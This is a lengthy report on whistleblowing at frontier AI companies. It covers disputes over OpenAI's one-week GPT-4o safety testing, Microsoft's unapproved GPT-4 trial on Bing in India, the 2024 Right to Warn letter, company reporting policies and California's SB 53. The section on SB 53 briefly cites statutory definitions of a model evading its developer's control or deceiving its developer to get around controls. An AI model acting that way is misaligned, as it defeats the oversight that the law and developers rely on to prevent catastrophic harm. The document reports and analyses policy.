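A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, whom the Post also quoted anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said that a week was enough to complete them. He said the team had rehearsed for weeks so that it could start as soon as the model was ready, and had booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also said that in April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new one produced alarming results.

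The fallback plan was a real safeguard because it let managers act on problems without missing the launch date. But it worked only if the tests could reveal any problems within a week and someone had time to think about the results. The preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, a new internal body that reviewed the scores and advised OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time for its analysis.

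OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had run "extensive" internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, and had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work. But her colleague on the preparedness team acknowledged that this was "not the best way to do it" and said OpenAI was rethinking its whole approach.

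Both sides agreed on how long the tests took, but not on whether that was long enough. The White House had not specified a number of days, so OpenAI could say it had kept its word, and its critics could reply that nobody had understood the promise to mean testing this fast. The critics expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were concerned about how OpenAI would behave when a more dangerous model was close to its launch date. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that outsiders had no real assurance that companies were following their internal policies.

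Held said that OpenAI would give the process more time in future, but this promise also didn't specify how much. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Biden White House had said only that it expected companies to meet their commitments, and since these were voluntary, it could not penalize companies for breaking them.

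### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, built OpenAI's models into its own products, including the search engine Bing. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. In a response to the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, ahead of any legal requirement, and that certain capability thresholds triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment".

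Microsoft tested an AI chatbot on Bing users in India, and anyone could have found out. By late November 2022, more than two months before the chatbot's launch in the West, testers were complaining on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum about its odd behavior. Futurism reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the posts after the launch. According to Semafor, Microsoft said in February 2023 that the Indian tests had used earlier models. The posts could not show whether a safety board had approved the test.

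That allegation came in June 2024 from Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. He told The New York Times, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He said he had been told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely. Kokotajlo spoke on the record, but his evidence was second-hand.

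Microsoft denied it. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The reference to a predecessor seems inconsistent with Microsoft's statement that the board's processes dated from 2021, although the board may have changed its name.

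Microsoft later reversed itself, and by the spring of 2026 it had confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news site that summarized a New Yorker investigation of Altman. In that account, Microsoft ran the test without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

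The confirmation makes Kokotajlo's account much more credible than it was in 2024, when readers had to choose between a former employee's hearsay and a large company's categorical statement. It is less clear that Microsoft broke a public promise. The board's review was an arrangement between two companies at the time of the test, and Microsoft's 2023 description of it came later. Microsoft could also argue that a limited trial was not a "release", though people in India were using the product. The description was still misleading, because readers would have assumed that a review process dating from 2021 had covered an unreleased GPT-4 on a public search engine.

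### Going to the press

None of these people had a clear legal right to make these disclosures. The companies had at most broken voluntary promises and an internal rule. California's section 1102.5 does not cover such breaches, and it does not include newspapers among the recipients of protected disclosures.

Anonymity was the only protection that the sources for the Fortune and Post articles had. The reporter knows who the source is, checks the account against others, asks the company for comment and publishes without the name. This protects the source only until the employer guesses who talked, which may not take long on a small team. If all six of Kahn's sources had been on the Superalignment team, they would have made up about a quarter of it. Employers can also search their own systems. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI went through all his communications before it fired him for allegedly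 leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers.

His case also suggests why an employee might go to a journalist before trying the company's own channels. He says he wrote a memo about OpenAI's weak defenses against espionage and sent it to the board after a serious security incident. He says the personnel department gave him a formal warning for this, and the company later told him the memo was the reason he was being fired and not just warned. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not responded to this account more than a week after the podcast.

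Journalists reported quickly and were fairly accurate on the basic facts. OpenAI confirmed the one-week test, and Microsoft eventually confirmed the use of GPT-4 in India. But reporters can't make a company hand over its records. A regulator with that power could have found out from Microsoft in 2024 which model Bing was running in India and whether the safety board had approved it. It could also have added up the compute that OpenAI gave the Superalignment team, though it would still have had to decide what "20%" meant. The records would not have settled the dispute over GPT-4o, which was about how much testing is enough.

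Courts can force people to answer questions, and in one case this produced evidence that the press could not get. In May 2026 Murati, who had left OpenAI, testified under oath in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, against the company and Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had once told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no". According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one.

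Murati had been one of OpenAI's most senior executives, and her account became public only because Elon Musk, a rich former backer, sued over something else. His claims were about OpenAI's shift from a nonprofit to a commercial business, and the judge dismissed them after a three-week trial, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

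## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and the companies' reporting policies

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from its exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to adopt four principles that would let staff warn about risks without punishment, including, if necessary, by making confidential information public. No company is known to have met all four. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published policies on how staff can report safety concerns, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published at most parts of such policies.

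### Who signed and what they argued

Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI, and four of them still did. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The four current OpenAI employees and two former ones signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only person to sign by name while working at one of the companies. The former OpenAI employees who signed by name included Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

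The signatories said that the companies had information others lacked about what their models could do, how well their protective measures worked, and how likely various harms were. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that special corporate structures would overcome these. "So long as there is no effective government oversight", they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable. But broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from taking their concerns to anyone except the company, and ordinary whistleblower laws focused on illegal conduct, while many of the risks were not yet regulated.

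This argument is strongest for hidden breaches, such as a skipped safety test, and weaker for general warnings about AI, which outsiders like Hinton can make just as well. It also depends on weak government oversight, so it would be less persuasive if a regulator could inspect the companies' files.

### What the first three principles would change

Under the letter's principle on criticism, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticizing it over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This would have ruled out OpenAI's exit agreements. "Hindering" seems broad enough to also cover excluding a critic from tender events. The principle does not mention dismissal or unvested equity, which for many employees is the larger sum at risk.

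**Anonymous reporting.** A company would give current and former staff a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A tester who knew that managers had skipped a biological weapons test could then alert regulators, directors who could order the test, and specialists who could judge how much the omission mattered. "Verifiably" presumably means that she would not have to trust the company's claim that it couldn't identify her. Managers might still guess who she was.

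**Open criticism.** Staff could raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with those three recipients, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. It is unclear whether this would let them disclose confidential facts with no commercial value, such as the single week that OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o. The fourth principle deals with confidential information separately, so the more cautious reading is that it would not.

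### Public disclosure as a last resort

Under the fourth principle, a company would not retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should use it first. They argued that until then, staff should remain free to go to the public.

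An employee could therefore go straight to a newspaper if her company had no adequate process for raising concerns, but if it had one, she would have to try it and see it fail. This gives companies a reason to build a good process, since surprise leaks are less likely when staff have to use it first.

Suppose the tester reports the skipped test through such a channel. If the board orders the test, the matter is resolved. If nobody acts, she can give a journalist the test schedule and the message telling her team to move on, and the company is not allowed to fire her for it. Documents like these can settle disputes that anonymous accounts leave open. A single internal record might have shown in 2024 whether Microsoft had used GPT-4 in India.

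The signatories did not define when a process has failed. If the directors read the tester's report and decide that the test was unnecessary, they will think the process worked, but she may think it failed. The signatories also set no time limit after which silence counts as failure, and did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate. A company's promise binds only the company. If the tester disclosed a trade secret, prosecutors could still charge her, and a business partner whose information she revealed could still sue.

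### The case against public disclosure

AI companies object mainly on the grounds of trade secrets. Executives fear that staff could release them under the guise of whistleblowing and make their companies unmanageable, according to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a 2025 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose such secrets. The signatories answer that staff should disclose no more than necessary and report internally first where they can. This is a good answer when a company has skipped a test, because revealing that gives a rival little useful information. It works less well if a company secretly adopts a training method that it had promised to avoid, since proving the breach might require describing the method.

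Security is a more serious concern, because nobody can choose who reads a published document or take it back. OpenAI (2026) cites its technology's implications for US national security as a reason for forbidding current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, apart from legally protected disclosures. If a model gives effective help with a biological weapon, a regulator or independent specialist can act on the details without publishing them. The signatories' offer to go to these recipients first therefore removes much of the danger, but it applies only if the company has an adequate process. At a company without one, only the employee's own judgement about what is "necessary" would protect the public from a dangerous disclosure.

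An employee can also be wrong about the risk, since she may see one team's results and not know that another team has run a similar test. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI describes evaluating safety concerns as "a high context endeavor" and tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Under the signatories' proposal, the employee would get a second opinion from an independent organisation before going public, but she could still reject it. This objection is weaker against reports of broken pledges than against warnings of danger.

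Public disclosure could also damage trust inside teams. Safety researchers need to write frankly about what might go wrong, and if they expect their messages to appear in a newspaper, they may write less down, which would also leave less evidence for any later investigation. The signatories did not address this problem directly, though public disclosure should be rare if people have to try other channels first. A journalist who worked on the documents leaked by Edward Snowden writes in the Transformer article that whistleblowers usually approach the media only as "an absolute last resort", and that almost all of them try an official channel first. This is one reporter's experience, but it suggests that the order the signatories proposed is close to what most whistleblowers already do.

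European law offers some evidence that the idea is workable. In an appendix to its policy, OpenAI tells staff in the European Union that the law may protect them if they go to the media after authorities or the company failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. This protection is limited to breaches of EU law, which is narrower than what the signatories wanted. But OpenAI already has some employees who may, in rare cases, lawfully take confidential information to a newspaper.

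### What the companies have published

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores the companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points, drawn mostly from international standards and EU law. The table gives each company's average score and its score on one point, protection for responsible disclosure to the media.

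| Company | Published by June 2026 | Average score | Media disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its own safety framework; a broader one is internal | 5.7 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | No policy; Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation | 5.6 | 10 |
| OpenAI | A full policy, first published in 2024 and revised in 2026 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy; the whistleblower policy is internal | 4.7 | 0 |
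| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 0 |

The scores are only a rough guide. The Institute counted companies' answers to its survey as well as their published documents, which is how Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI without publishing a policy. Some scores also look wrong. OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes a reporting line that lets the company reply to people without learning who they are.

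#### OpenAI

OpenAI opened this reporting line, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, before the letter appeared. The company published a three-page policy that October and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. Staff can report concerns anonymously to the Compliance team, which manages the line. They may also go to government agencies without telling the company, and OpenAI promises not to punish them for it.

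OpenAI's new policy divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct includes intentional violations of company policies on safe testing. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days, has investigators gather documents and interview people, and promises an update within 30 days. But the policy also lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", the company's frontier safety framework, as an example of an AI Safety Concern. For these, Compliance checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may close the matter if it concludes that they did, or refer it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI states that this is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline. A skipped test could therefore get a full investigation or a much lighter review, depending on how Compliance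 classifies it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Karl Koch's organisation, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the revised policy fully or partly meets eight of them, and calls it the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI welcomes the separate category for safety concerns, but criticizes the lack of a right to appeal and doubts that employees could enforce the promise not to retaliate. In the United States, a company's internal policy generally creates no enforceable rights unless the company explicitly states that it does.

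#### Anthropic

Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. Koch welcomed the company's decision to publish without pressure from regulators or scandal, though California's SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, took effect the following month. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework. Staff report through software run by an outside company, and their reports normally go to the executive responsible for the framework.

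In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly and update its board each quarter. If a report concerns the executive responsible for the framework, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also promises to show at least 200 employees the unredacted versions of its reports on model risks. This could help expose a breach, because more people could notice if the public version were misleading.

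Anthropic's process is stronger than OpenAI's for reporting a skipped test, because Anthropic promises to investigate whether or not anyone broke the rules on purpose. But the process covers only commitments still in the framework, so employees can't use it to report a breach of a promise the company has withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute criticizes Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development when it revised the framework in February 2026.

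#### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Institute urged Google DeepMind to publish a full policy, but a year later the company still had not. Most of what is known about the internal policy comes from the Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey in which Google DeepMind said that staff may report breaches of its safety framework and misleading statements made to evaluators or the public.

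Meta told the Institute in 2026 that it was developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its safety framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, but every report will go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, among others. These executives may have made the decision that an employee wants to report. xAI answered the 2025 survey but not the 2026 one. In 2025 it said that its policy covered violations of the law, but it did not select breaches of its own safety framework from the list of options. The policy would probably not cover an xAI tester who reported a skipped voluntary test.

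### Whether any company has met the principles

Anthropic has come closest to meeting the letter's request on criticism. It promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clause exists. OpenAI told the Institute that it uses such clauses only where the company and the employee agree not to criticize each other, but it has not clearly promised critics access to share sales. Google DeepMind said its agreements may limit public disclosure, though not reports to regulators.

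Contrary to what the signatories asked, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The memoir is mainly about Facebook's conduct, not AI safety, but the Institute concluded that enforcing its non-disparagement agreement undermined Meta's otherwise reasonable policy scores.

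No company offers the anonymous reporting process that the signatories described. At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the board, and at Anthropic the anonymous channel covers only the safety framework. Neither company sends reports to an independent organisation that could assess them. OpenAI says it cannot see data that would identify someone using its Integrity Line, but it gives employees no way to verify this.

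Open criticism is harder to assess because it depends on how managers behave. Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses protects some public criticism. OpenAI's policy encourages debate inside the company, but OpenAI told the Institute that its confidentiality clauses could affect "some forms of public disclosure". Neither company has clearly promised that staff may raise safety concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.

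No published policy meets the principle on disclosing confidential information to the public. OpenAI lists "media leaks" among its examples of misconduct, and its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 involves a similar dispute over the line between raising concerns and mishandling secrets. Yet when the Institute asked in 2025 whether companies protected disclosures to outsiders, including journalists, if internal channels failed, OpenAI chose the answer "full". It explained in a note that its policy protected disclosures to government agencies, a much narrower promise.

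Anthropic and Google DeepMind also answered "full". The Institute later gave Anthropic 0 and Google DeepMind 10 on this point. Google DeepMind may therefore have accepted something close to the signatories' most controversial demand, but only in an internal policy that outsiders cannot read. An employee would be unwise to rely on a survey answer when deciding whether to talk to a journalist.

### Do staff know about the channels and trust them?

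No survey of AI company staff on this question appears to be public. The Institute says good evidence would be an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the nine companies in its 2026 index supplied one. All nine also scored 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work, for example by tracking retaliation or the satisfaction of people who made reports. Companies in other industries, such as Siemens and Volkswagen, publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and, according to AIWI, has informally shared some usage figures with METR, but it has not committed to publishing them regularly.

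AIWI says that many employees learn too late that their company has a reporting system, but gives no figures. It also cites SEC statistics that might make employees who do know about the system hesitate to use it. In 2021, 75 percent of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, while 95 percent of people in documented retaliation cases had done so. The difference does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous, since employers can hardly punish people for reports they don't know about. But it explains why the National Whistleblower Center, led by Stephen Kohn, the lawyer behind the OpenAI complaint, generally advises insiders not to report through company channels.

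Asking staff directly has been difficult. When AIWI campaigned among one company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels, the company sent a cease-and-desist letter. Koch declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with its managers.

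## California's SB 53

The reporting policies of OpenAI and Anthropic are themselves promises, which the companies can revise. Since January 1, 2026, California law has provided some of the same protection at the largest developers. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires these developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework. A tester who reports that her company skipped a test promised in the framework is therefore reporting a violation of law, and California already barred employers from punishing employees for such reports.

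### How a framework becomes binding

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company recognizes dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so companies decide what to promise.

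A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

If a large developer fails to follow its own framework, the state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A large developer that skipped a promised biological weapons test, then wrote in its safety report that it had completed every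 assessment, might commit two violations. The ban on false statements has an exception for those made reasonably and in good faith, which could help a company whose managers didn't know about the skipped test, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception.

Companies can still loosen their promises, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Journalists can then notice the change without an insider's help. But on a literal reading, a company could drop a test from its framework, release the model the next day and publish the change a month later. If a tester reported the missing test in the meantime, there might be no violation, and her protection would depend on whether she had reasonably believed there was one.

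A skipped test leaves no public trace, and the state has no routine way of detecting it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), lawmakers dropped the audits to meet opponents' concerns, and also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. As a result, the law relies more on insiders to report violations but protects fewer of them.

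### Who may report what

SB 53 adds section 1107.1 to the California Labor Code for certain employees of frontier developers. It works alongside section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law.

| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | Covered employees of a frontier developer |
| What they may report | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law is broken |
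| To whom | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
| Required belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

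- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it causes death, injury or property loss. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such behavior.

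This list determines which employees are protected, based on their jobs. Covered employees can report a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken its framework, before any harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, misread the list when it concluded that employees are mostly protected only after someone has been hurt. It also took a clause on equity to mean that whistleblowers couldn't sue over a fall in the company's share value after a disclosure, but the clause appears only to prevent such a fall from counting toward the $1 billion in damage.

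It is unclear whether "a federal authority" includes a member of Congress. LawAI and *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) both raise the question. A cautious employee would go to the Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the office must keep callers' identities confidential during its initial review. This partly answers LawAI's complaint that the external channels guarantee neither anonymity nor confidentiality. The public can't obtain covered employees' reports through records requests.

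Frontier developers may not make contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to these recipients. A clause requiring the company's consent before an employee speaks to federal authorities, like the one alleged in the 2024 complaint about OpenAI, would now be illegal if it covered these reports. But SB 53 doesn't stop a company from paying an employee not to talk to the press. The terms Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign mostly concerned public criticism, which the law doesn't address.

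### Internal reports and retaliation claims

A large frontier developer must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report violations and catastrophic dangers to the company anonymously. Every month, it must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and the actions it has taken. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

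These duties go beyond OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadline for handling "AI Safety Concerns" and under which they may never reach the board. If a covered employee at OpenAI uses the required channel to report a skipped test, the company must give her monthly updates and its directors a quarterly account, regardless of how its Compliance team classifies the report.

The channel has weaknesses. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't define "reasonable", so a company could let its own lawyers run the channel, although their duty is to the company. The law also doesn't forbid the company from identifying who made a report, which is easier if only a small safety team may use the channel. An employee may use the channel if she reports in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe her report is true. Someone who reports an honest suspicion without reasonable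 cause could therefore lose her anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company retaliates.

A covered employee who claims her company punished her for a report must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. A similar rule applies to claims under Section 1102.5.

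She can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider whether refusing would frighten other covered employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Such an order could matter a great deal to foreign researchers whose visas depend on their jobs.

It is less clear what a whistleblower could win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, says that employees may claim damages and legal fees. Luskin objects that section 1107.1 mentions fees and court orders but doesn't specify back pay or damages. The omission may matter less because the section adds to the remedies in other California laws. Luskin's point about arbitration is probably more important.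 SB 53 permits agreements that send disputes to a private arbitrator, so evidence about a skipped test might never come out in open court.

### One skipped test in four situations

Suppose a tester in California discovers that her company, a large frontier developer, released a new frontier model without running a biological weapons test it had promised in its framework.

If she tells the Attorney General, both sections probably protect her. Section 1102.5 applies whatever her job title is, because the company broke a state law. As a tester for catastrophic risks, she is also very likely a covered employee. She doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. If another team did run the test, she is still protected as long as she had good grounds for her belief. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to officials should now cover her too, since she is reporting a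 suspected violation. The company's best defense may be the wording of its framework. If the framework promised the test only "where appropriate", the company's lawyers could argue that she had no reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

If she tells a journalist, neither section protects her, even if she believes people are in immediate danger. The company could fire her and sue her under her NDA. Going to the Attorney General first wouldn't make a later leak safe. The company would say that it fired her for the leak. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but confidential documents published in a newspaper would help its case a great deal.

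If she is a contractor, the Labor Code generally doesn't protect her, because it covers employees. LawAI thinks a court could treat her as an employee if she works full-time for the company on a long contract. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check their contractors' agreements because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly responsible as employers. A tester at an independent evaluator such as METR would have a much weaker argument that she is the developer's employee. The tester could probably disclose a trade secret to the Attorney General without liability under trade-secret law, but the developer could end her access the same day.

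If her employer is below the computing threshold, SB 53 doesn't apply. The company has broken a voluntary promise, as it would have before 2026, and section 1102.5 protects her only if she reasonably believed it had broken some law. She might believe so if she had good reason to think the company had used more than 10^26 operations, but testers don't necessarily see computing figures.

A startup above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue has no legal duty to follow a framework, so it can legally skip the test. But if it falsely told the public that it had run the test, that would be a violation an employee could report.

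### Which companies and models are covered

In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large one. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so an outsider's list could include companies that don't qualify or omit ones that do.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to what SB 53 counts.

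The law may still cover Anthropic. Training a single model above the threshold, or starting to train one, makes a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and a commenter under backslashN's post thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably exceeded the threshold.

It is less clear which of a covered company's models the duty applies to. The law requires a framework for the developer's "frontier models", and a model trained with less than 10^26 operations isn't one, however capable it is. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a biological weapons test on every new model, and managers skip it for one below the threshold. A tester could argue that the company must follow the whole document it published. The company could reply that the law makes only the part about frontier models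 binding. No court appears to have settled this.

The rules on reporting danger are broader because SB 53's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model of any size. At a covered company, the tester could therefore report that a smaller model was dangerous, even if its release was legal. But she would need some evidence of danger, which the skipped test was meant to provide.

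Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms. If he is right, a fixed computing threshold will miss more and more capable models. Lawmakers seem to have expected the opposite problem. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in 2025 that progress in AI came mostly from using more resources in training, and cited a projection that some models would use about 100 times more computing power in 2026 than in 2023.

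An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a company, which would also help employees who are unsure of their rights. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing the law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

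The revenue threshold has critics too. *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control written before the bill passed, argues that a model isn't safer just because a small startup trained it. The post opposes the whole law, but this objection is sound by the law's own reasoning. The Legislature partly conceded the point by noting in the law that smaller companies' models might need further legislation. The usual defense of the threshold is that compliance is expensive and would hold back new competitors.

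### Arguments over the protections

LawAI's main concern about the term "covered employee" is that its scope is unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. This uncertainty matters more for someone who sees a lawful but dangerous decision than for someone who sees a broken pledge, because SB 53 expressly preserves every employee's right to report violations under section 1102.5. Companies must notify all covered employees of their rights, either by posting notices at work or by writing to them each year. A company that writes to particular employees will find it hard to argue later that they weren't covered.

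Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrow definition to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that protecting too many people would increase the number who might misuse the law, and that his group took the companies' fears about trade secrets seriously. Limiting reports of danger to specialists may also make the reports better informed. But trade secrets are a rather weak reason for excluding other staff, because the law protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, and telling the Attorney General a secret does not make it public.

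The same argument counts against leaving out contractors. Early drafts covered contractors and board members, and the expert panel appointed by Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties. The newspaper asked Wiener's office who had wanted the coverage narrowed, and got no answer. There was precedent for covering contractors, since federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads protect them. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, add that outside evaluators are well placed to judge a model and don't face the same conflicts as staff, yet a developer's NDA can stop them from going to its board or a regulator. Their exclusion seems to be the law's most serious omission, since they are among the few people besides employees who can see a hidden breach.

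The high threshold for catastrophic risk has drawn the most ridicule. A danger that threatens 49 people doesn't qualify, and neither does one that would kill hundreds in separate incidents. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether she was protected. That overstates the difficulty, because the law requires reasonable cause to believe the risk exists, not proof. But an engineer worried about her job may take little comfort in this, since she would still have to estimate the size of a disaster that has never happened and hope a judge found the estimate reasonable.

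The definition also excludes some large harms. If criminals use a model to steal a billion dollars, the theft doesn't count as long as people direct the model. Harm from lawful federal government activity doesn't count either. Luskin compares this with the nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but damaged people's health. A federal bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" with no minimum number of deaths.

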